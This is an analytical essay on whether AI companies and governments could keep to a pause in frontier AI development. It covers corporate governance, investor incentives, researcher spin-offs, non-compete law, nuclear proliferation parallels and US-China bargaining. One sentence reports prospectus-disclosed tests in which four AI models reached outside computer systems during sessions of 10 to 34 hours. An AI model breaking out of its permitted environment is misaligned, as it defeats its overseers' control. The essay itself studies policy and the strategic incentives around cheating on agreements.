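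Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them a defence if they choose safety over profit, but does not require them to do so. The public cannot sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue.

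Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Its majority also depends on a seventh director. The trust nominates this director but can appoint or remove them only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

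The founders' votes protect Anthropic from investors who want it to speed up or slow down, so they are a safeguard mainly if the founders remain cautious. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens one motive for haste, but each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and 20% of that is still a large sum.

There is little evidence that the benefit structure has changed a decision. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, so they were in place for the November delay, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. Anthropic's status as a benefit corporation did not stop it from weakening its pause pledge in February. The clearest case of an unusual board using its power is at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been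 consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, when many were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman was back within five days.

### How investors took the November delay

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Associated Press. The $14.57 rise added nearly $200 billion to the company's value, about 80 times the $2.5 billion estimated above for a six-week delay. Investors may have reasoned that a serious accident would cost Anthropic far more than a late model. Business customers may also prefer a supplier that takes its time over security.

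The share price is a poor test of that view. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, reports that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes that same day, which forces funds that track them to buy. Investors also already knew part of the news. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It had also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so those who bought shares in November had accepted that risk.

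Investors reacted very differently when they feared restrictions on the whole industry. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and the valuation prospective buyers discussed for Anthropic dropped from $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Hindustan Times links the change in mood to worries about AI spending and possible new obstacles to building data centres. Investors seem to tolerate a six-week delay at one company but would fear a binding pause for all of them, even though such a pause would protect each company from losing customers to its rivals.

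Karpf judges the listing itself more harshly. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A defender of Anthropic could reply that the listing makes a pause easier to afford, because the company no longer needs a new funding round every few months.

Listing also forced Anthropic to disclose more. Its prospectus contained about 94 pages on risks, including previously undisclosed tests in which four models had reached outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits, so these statements are more credible than a blog post, but they are not verification. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

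### Governments can pay for decades

A government does not have to sell a model or persuade investors to fund the next one. In March 2025 China announced a state-backed venture fund intended to channel about 1 trillion yuan, then about $138 billion, into AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Anthropic raised about eight times as much in one week, so most frontier development in the United States is privately funded. The federal government could take over that funding. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's training, research and internal computing cost about $15 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of federal spending.

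Governments can also hide large spending programmes. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. The $103 billion a year that Anthropic's largest contracts will cost would be much harder to hide, because it is more than a tenth of the US defence budget.

Public funding can also be cut off. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it, because the estimated cost had passed $10 billion and lawmakers wanted to cut the deficit. Elections can change a government's priorities every few years, though a one-party state avoids this source of interruption.

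Suppliers push against restraint. In 2012 the US Army wanted to stop upgrading its Abrams tanks for several years to save money, but Congress kept paying for the work, which supported jobs at a plant in Ohio and at suppliers across the country. Chipmakers, data centre builders and military AI contractors would have similar reasons to oppose a pause. A ministry whose budget depended on an AI programme would also have reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

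### When money favours cheating

A shortage of money tends to push states towards restraint and AI companies away from it. A state saves money when it stops an expensive programme. Soviet military spending was a heavy burden on the economy in the 1980s, and relieving it was one of Mikhail Gorbachev's reasons for seeking arms control. A company that has already committed to paying for its chips saves little by stopping, and may lose the investors who would have paid for them.

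In Gan's model, saved development costs account for 0.6 of the 2.5 that each side gets from pausing together. If fixed contracts wiped out that saving, a mutual pause would be worth 1.9. A side would then gain 1.3 (3.2 − 1.9) by breaking out undetected and lose 0.9 (1.9 − 1.0) if caught, so deterrence would require a 59% chance of detection instead of 32%. The model describes countries, but the version without the saving fits companies with large unbreakable contracts better than the original does.

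A company's need for investment gives it the strongest reason to break a promise when it is running out of cash and needs a better model to raise more. But if it breaks the promise secretly, it cannot show investors the model without revealing the violation. It might therefore prefer to withdraw openly or relabel its capability research as safety work. It could also train in secret and release the model as soon as the pause ended, if it had enough cash to last until then.

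Government money suits a long, secret violation better than investors' money does. A state can keep a small programme going for years without a product, and no lender will demand repayment if it fails. The temptation to cheat is probably strongest for a state that can easily afford the programme and fears that its rival is cheating too.

Some governments now have money invested in AI companies that they might agree to restrain. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, both invested in OpenAI's March funding round. If their governments joined an agreement to pause, they would be asking OpenAI to risk their own investments.

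## Researchers who leave and the companies they found

A company's promise to slow down binds the company but not its employees, so staff who leave can undermine its restraint. Researchers who dislike a pause can take what they know to a rival that is still working at full speed, or found a company that has signed nothing. Investors who dislike the pause can also move their money to such companies. Whistleblowers make violations easier to catch, but a researcher who leaves to continue the work elsewhere has not broken any promise.

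### Who has left, and why

Anthropic began as a spin-off, a company founded by people who left an employer in the same industry. Amodei and several colleagues quit OpenAI in late 2020, partly over its approach to safety, and their new company raised $124 million in May 2021. Amodei writes that the founders expected AI to be less risky overall if they started a careful company than if they did not.

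Safe Superintelligence (SSI) also came out of a dispute at OpenAI. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after taking part in the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and founded SSI a month later. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* describes SSI's only stated goal as a "straight-shot" sprint to safe superintelligence. Both groups left at least partly because they wanted more caution, but each started another company that joined the race.

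Other founders wanted to develop AI faster or pursue different goals. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 to make AI easier to understand and adapt. Two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Mirendil's two founders left Anthropic in December 2025 after about a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*. The company plans to sell the kind of automated AI research that the largest companies keep for themselves. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says the company wants to bring the benefits of science to the world "much faster". Discovery Loop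 has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. Its investors include Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote GovAI's paper on how a small lead in AI could become decisive.

Some researchers leave to found companies that add little to the AI race. TypeSafe AI, co-founded by a former OpenAI researcher, raised $870 million in October for a model that outputs probabilities for software to act on, rather than text, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher was in talks in July to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company.

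None of these founders is known to have left because an employer slowed down, but the companies had barely begun to do so. The cases are good evidence that well-known researchers can raise money easily, but they cannot show how many people would leave because of a long pause.

### Disagreement as a cause of new companies

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), Klepper and Thompson studied how leading spin-offs began in the American car, semiconductor and laser industries. Many of the founders had failed to persuade their employer to back an idea. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips, produced 24 spin-offs. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, after tensions with its parent company and trouble turning research into products.

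In their model, each manager has a view of the best strategy, and the company follows a weighted average of these views. A manager who disagrees sees a loss equal to the square of the gap between that strategy and the one they prefer. The manager leaves when that loss reaches k, the cost of starting a company.

Suppose the strategy is the speed of capability research on a scale from 0 to 10, the company works at 6, and k is 20. A researcher who prefers 9 has a loss of 3² = 9, and a colleague who prefers 2 has a loss of 4² = 16, so both stay. If the company slows to 4, the first researcher's loss rises to 25 and she leaves, while her colleague's falls to 4. The company becomes more cautious without her, but she can work at the speed she prefers elsewhere. If eager investors had already cut k to 8, both would have left before the slowdown.

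Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many spin-offs were founded to continue old ideas that the parent company was abandoning. Staff whose employer stops capability research are in a similar position. A pause with an end date might persuade some of them to wait.

The case studies rely partly on founders' own accounts, and founders may prefer to remember a quarrel over ideas rather than one over money. But the wider statistics that Klepper and Thompson collect show that more successful companies produced more spin-offs, and that spin-offs generally did better than other new companies. The companies that would have to pause are therefore the ones whose departing staff are most likely to build a serious competitor.

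### What employers can do to keep knowledge in

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving, typically a year or two. Michigan refused to enforce such agreements from 1905 until March 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban on them, apparently by accident, while replacing several old antitrust laws.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used the mistake to test whether non-competes keep people in their jobs. They followed 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had filed patents in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and compared the trend in moves in Michigan with that in the other states.

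Their 2008 draft estimated that the change cut moves by 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. In *Non-compete Agreements*, two of the researchers, Marx and Fleming, later gave a figure of 8.1%. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow skills, which probably describes many people who train frontier models. The size of the effect is uncertain because patents miss some moves and do not show who had signed a non-compete.

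Non-competes can keep people from working for competitors even when employers don't sue. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs also left the industry, although their former employers had not sued any of them.

California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has refused to enforce non-competes since the 19th century. Marx and Fleming explain that, with a few exceptions, its law voids agreements that keep people out of a lawful line of work. If the state dropped the ban and moves fell by 8.1%, about 92 of every 100 researchers who would have moved would still do so. The change would probably hinder new companies most, because Michigan inventors who moved after 1985 were more likely to join large firms.

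California companies can still sue a departing employee who takes trade secrets, such as unpublished training methods, source code or model weights. Every state has laws against revealing a former employer's secrets (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009), and stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. The engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in January 2016. Uber bought his new company and in 2018 settled with Waymo, Google's sister company, for shares worth about $245 million. A judge sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

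Trade-secret law does not cover general skill. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed could save a new employer months without copying any files, and her old employer would struggle to prove that she had told anyone. Courts in some states will block a move if the employee could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets, but California's courts will not.

Companies that paused together could promise not to hire one another's staff, but that would create another antitrust problem. In 2010 the Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple, Google and Intel, end similar agreements, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A no-hire promise also would not stop researchers from founding their own companies.

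### Whether a newcomer could reach the frontier

New companies have raised large sums, but frontier development costs far more. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $15 billion a year on computing for training, research and its own use. The last column shows how long each company's money would cover that bill:

| Company | Founders' former employer | Money raised | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
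| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 | 3 days |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI (Sutskever) | About $7 billion by August 2026 | 170 days |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (Murati) | $2 billion, July 2025 | 49 days |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | $200 million, June 2026 | 5 days |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | 29 days |

The SSI figure comes from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) and is rough, because Nvidia did not disclose how much it invested in July. Press estimates of the total SSI had raised before then range from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion.

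A pause would make the frontier easier to reach, because the leaders would stop advancing while the cost of catching up fell. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost $125 million two years later, and Discovery Loop could pay for nine such runs. The cost might fall more slowly than that, because the frontier companies that produced much of this progress would have stopped looking for more. Still, a pause of a year or two that left newcomers free to continue would give them a good chance of catching up.

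Automated AI researchers could lower the barrier if a newcomer mainly lacks skilled people. Dean claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as what the team has seen elsewhere, which would make 43 people equivalent to at least 430. He mentions "various metrics" without giving them, and a company that is recruiting has reason to be optimistic. But if chips are the limit on research, automation would raise the barrier, because a company with 100 times as many chips could run about 100 times as many AI researchers. Frontier companies can also reserve their best models for their own staff, or forbid customers in their terms of service from using the models to build competing systems.

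Chipmakers can help new companies overcome the barrier to entry. Nvidia's investment should let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. 余 (2026) notes in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia has also combined money and computing in its dealings with Thinking Machines Lab. A pause that restricted sales of chips and cloud computing would therefore affect even companies that had not promised to pause.

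The current state laws do this poorly. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would probably not apply to SSI, which has billions of dollars but no product. A law based only on the computing power used in training would cover SSI.

### When recruits prefer caution

People who change jobs can also spread safety practices. Amodei claims that rivals copy a practice once a few recruits have cited it, but this depends on recruits being free to choose among competitors. California's ban on non-competes helps protect that freedom, though it also lets staff leave a company that pauses. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

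Companies compete for recruits, many of whom may want to work on the most capable models. A company that paused alone could therefore lose candidates to rivals and feel pressure to resume. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Staff could make the same threat if a board ordered a long pause that most of them opposed.

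### How states hold on to scientists

A government can stop its scientists from leaving, which a Californian employer cannot do. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving China. These limits make it harder for researchers to take knowledge out of the country and for an insider to escape and report a secret programme. They may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home.

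The United States lets most researchers travel, but it can restrict what they do abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many stopped work there within days. A similar rule could forbid Americans, wherever they are, to work for foreign AI developers during a pause.

Immigration policy affects where researchers settle. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology workers use, and in October China opened a visa for young foreign science graduates.

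A government can also lose knowledge by driving a scientist away. Qian Xuesen was a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist links. They restricted his movements until 1955, when they let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

Spies can move knowledge without the government's consent. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while setting up his own company in China.

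### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, used knowledge from the Dutch nuclear industry to help four other countries. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs and details of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan in December 1975. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons programme did not break the treaty. Pakistan could make highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

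From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen and workshops in places such as Dubai, Malaysia and Switzerland. All three buyers belonged to the treaty when the sales began. An AI company outside a pause could do something similar by selling capability research to companies that had promised not to do such research themselves. Such a service is at least commercially plausible, since Mirendil plans to sell automated AI research to other organisations.

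Western governments had suspected Khan for decades. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in 1975 because it wanted to watch him. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, four months after the seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

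Pakistan took several years to turn Khan's documents into working centrifuges, and each of his customers needed thousands of precisely made parts that inspectors could intercept. A stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief loaded it onto enough chips. Inspectors might still find the chips a country needed to train the model's successor, but they would have no shipment of parts to seize.

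## How domestic politics ties company restraint to interstate agreements

Many Pakistanis regarded Abdul Qadeer Khan as a national hero when he confessed in 2004, which probably helps explain why their president pardoned him so quickly. However much the president wanted to please Washington, he could offer only what his own country would tolerate. An American president who wanted to agree on a slowdown with China would have the same difficulty, because the terms would have to suit Congress, voters and the AI companies as well as Beijing.

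In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign governments and at another with legislators, officials and interest groups from home. A ratifier is anyone at the home table whose approval the deal needs, with or without a formal vote. The US Senate votes formally, and a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Ratifiers can also be unelected, like Japan's armed forces, which had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930.

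Putnam calls all the international deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

### Bargaining over a waiting period

Suppose the United States and China negotiate a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. The positions below are invented:

| Party | Shortest wait it accepts | Longest wait it accepts |
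|---|---|---|
| US government | 0 days | 30 days |
| Congress | 14 days | 90 days |
| China | 0 days | 45 days |

Any wait from 14 to 30 days satisfies the White House, Congress and China. Now suppose AI companies persuade the White House to accept no more than 10 days. Congress still wants at least 14, so no wait satisfies all three, even though neither Congress nor China has changed its position.

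A more cautious ratifier can have the same effect. If the White House stayed at 30 days but an accident led Congress to insist on at least 40, a wait of 40 to 45 days would suit Congress and China but not the president, who would have to sign the agreement.

These limits can move, because ratifiers usually have to accept or reject a deal as a whole. A senator who prefers 60 days may vote for 20 if the alternative is no wait. A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator. If China offered five days, the Americans could truthfully reply that Congress would reject anything under 14. President Carter's negotiators used this argument in the Panama Canal talks, warning the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. If both sides use it, they may fail to reach a deal.

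### Promises that domestic politics breaks

A government defects voluntarily when it chooses to cheat. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government means to keep a promise but domestic politics later prevents it from doing so. In trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule that raised duties on some imported chemicals, but Congress refused to pass the change.

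Congress could break an AI agreement in the same way, by rejecting the law that would bind American companies or by repealing it later. Either would be public, so China could resume work immediately and would lose little. A company that secretly kept training would do more damage. If five American companies each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement without their own government noticing, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if the president is sincere.

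If China discovered that an American company had violated the agreement, it could not easily tell whether Washington had allowed the violation. Putnam notes that a government may present deliberate cheating as a domestic failure. The penalties in a treaty fall on the state, so they deter a company only if its government passes them on. Before signing, China would therefore have to consider how well the United States polices OpenAI and Anthropic.

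### Each side suspects the other's restraint

American companies cite China as a reason not to stop, and in September the president made a similar argument against their proposals to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

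The two accusations cannot both be right, but each narrows the range of possible deals. An American senator who supports a pause has to answer the charge that it helps China, while a Chinese official who supports one has to explain why it is not a plan to keep China behind. Beijing had already made this complaint before Amodei's essay. In June, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation.

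### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi had already agreed to an official AI dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, held the first session during their 20–23 September meetings, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own version of what they had agreed:

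| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the name "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

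Neither text limits what anyone may build. The American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them an "important pathway" to worldwide AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both officials were probably also reassuring people at home. A vague text is easier to ratify because each side can describe it differently, but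 the disagreement returns when someone has to apply it.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a modest step, but it goes beyond a hotline because two governments that test models in similar ways could later agree on a limit that both know how to measure.

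### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship.

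Trump told the summit the same day that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Guardrails that cover only dangers such as terrorism or military accidents would be compatible with what he told the summit, but a limit on training would be hard to reconcile with it.

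The most specific result of the talks was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The promise also leaves both countries free to train stronger models, so it is not evidence that they would accept a pause.

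The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. In the meantime, VOA reports, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. She is only one House member, but her party will control both chambers from January. In the example, more members with her position would raise the shortest wait Congress accepts, perhaps beyond what the White House would sign.

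### Chip controls as leverage and as provocation

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. That access had let Chinese organisations rent computing power they could not legally buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could also retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month.

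Washington can use export controls as leverage if it is willing to relax them in return for restraint. At Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to end controls on domestic oil prices, and each leader could point to the other's concession. An AI deal could similarly trade access to chips for a longer wait. Suppose the November rules had cut the longest wait China would accept from 45 days to 10, because Chinese officials saw no point in helping a country that was restricting their access to chips. There would no longer be a wait that both countries would accept, but relaxing the rules might restore one.

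The bargaining is not currently set up for that exchange. The trade board that the two countries created after the May summit covers "non-sensitive goods" and excludes advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. However, Bessent and He handle both tariffs and AI, which could make a package easier to negotiate but could also let a dispute over chips disrupt the AI talks.

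Relief from chip export controls also has to be valuable to China. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought those efforts were probably many years behind. If so, access to newer chips would still be valuable, but Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Relaxing the rules on newer ones would also increase what a secret Chinese project could gain, so the United States would need better verification in return.

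Washington is divided over the controls. KJZZ reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Yet Lutnick's department issued the November rules, which the Treasury and State departments helped to draft. These divisions illustrate why Putnam recommends treating "the state" as a plural noun. In The Straits Times, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Xi's team to negotiate with "the friendly pockets of Trump's team". If it did, China would be trying to influence domestic bargaining in the United States directly.

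### Companies and the state in China

China has ratifiers as well, including the Communist Party leadership, the armed forces, ministries and provincial governments, but no opposition party that could win an election and repeal a deal. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to a large Chinese company's independence, because private and state-owned companies both depend on official favour and carry out official policy.

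The Chinese state has several ways to direct private companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though the assessments focus largely on unlawful and politically sensitive content.

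Despite these powers, officials do not control everything a company does. Strider estimates that China's AI data centre capacity reached more than double the government's target, which suggests that companies and provinces sometimes exceed national plans. Chinese buyers also buy American chips through smugglers. Beijing could therefore defect involuntarily too, if a company or province secretly kept training against its orders.

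Beijing could probably stop a company faster than Washington could, and it would face fewer courts, journalists and opposition politicians. The same power would let it order a company to cheat in secret. American officials would probably blame Beijing for any violation by a Chinese developer, even if the Chinese government hadn't known about it.

### How each level could help the other

A company's safety arrangements could become part of a treaty. In nuclear inspections, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them independently. A treaty on AI could similarly start with domestic evaluators like those now inside Anthropic and let the other country test their methods. Foreign inspectors would then need less access to the models themselves, which would reduce the danger of showing a rival too much but not remove it. A law would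 first have to make the evaluators compulsory and independent of the companies, or China would have little reason to trust them.

The incident channel between governments also depends on companies. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to connect it with its own tests. If it had then taken the full 15 days that California's law allows for reporting covered incidents, state officials would have heard 24 days after the attack began, and they have no hotline to Beijing. The channel will be slow unless a federal law requires companies to report quickly.

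An interstate agreement can also make it easier for companies to restrain themselves. If Congress wrote a treaty into American law, the companies would not need an antitrust waiver, and their argument that stopping means losing to China would be weaker.

Companies can also make a treaty less likely. In August 2025 investors and executives including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side. Leading the Future's spending lowers the longest wait that politicians will accept, while Anthropic's raises the shortest. Neither widens the range of acceptable waits unless it makes politicians more willing to compromise.

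### Whether domestic restraint should come first

Supporters of regulating domestic companies first argue that a government must show it can control its own companies before a rival will trust its promises. American rules would also produce the evaluators, reporting duties and definitions that a treaty needs. Slower American companies would also give Chinese ones less to copy.

The opposing argument is that domestic restraint cannot last without an international deal, because each new Chinese model would strengthen the case for repeal and companies would tell Congress that their sacrifice was helping China.

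How long the United States could wait alone depends on its lead. Amodei puts it at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. The table uses Häggström's assumption of six more generations of models, with no American progress during the waits and no slowdown in China:

| Wait per generation | Total delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 46% | 23% |
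| 30 days | 180 days | 99% | 49% |
| 60 days | 360 days | All of it, and as much again | 99% |
| 90 days | 540 days | Nearly three times the lead | About one and a half times the lead |

The real losses would probably be smaller, because American companies could use older models during the waits and China would have less to copy. The 14-day wait that Anthropic already applies looks short enough to become a national rule without Chinese agreement, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress could still use up the whole lead. Because he also wants democracies to stay ahead, his longer wait seems to need a matching Chinese rule sooner than his order of steps suggests.

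The Bonn deal gives some support to both sides of the argument. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to win alone. West Germany and Japan carried out their main promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Carter still kept his word, although he could have taken the benefit and done nothing. But the three governments were allies, and they had agreed on the exchange before any of them acted. The deal is therefore better evidence for signing together and acting in turn than for acting alone and hoping a rival follows.

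Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a 14-day wait now and extending it to 30 days if China adopted the same rule and allowed verification. China would have a reason to match the rule, because doing so would slow American industry further, and the United States would bear only the shorter delay if China refused. An independent body would have to decide whether China had complied, because a president who disliked the longer wait could always judge the evidence inadequate.

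A statute would also be harder to abandon than a personal understanding. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and he has two years left in office. His successor could drop the joint guardrails on the first day in office, but would need Congress to repeal a statutory waiting period.

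## Whose defection is harder to contain near self-improving AI

An agreement to slow down could hold for years and still fail in its last few months, when AI is close to building its own successors and a lead is worth most. Cooperation also tends to break down once both sides expect it to end. The first section's formula covers greed but not fear, and including fear requires two more quantities.

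Let q be the chance, in a party's own judgement, that its rival is cheating. Let S be what the party loses if the rival overtakes it while it complies. Complying then costs qS on average instead of nothing. Assume that a violation nobody stops in time brings the prize G and also keeps the party from falling behind. A violator caught in time pays the penalty L, and the rival may still overtake it. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − p(L + qS), compared with −qS for complying, so it pays when

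(1 − p)(G + qS) > pL.

The detection probability needed to deter is therefore (G + qS)/(G + qS + L).

| Situation | G | q | S | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first section's example | 100 | 0 | 500 | 25 | 80% |
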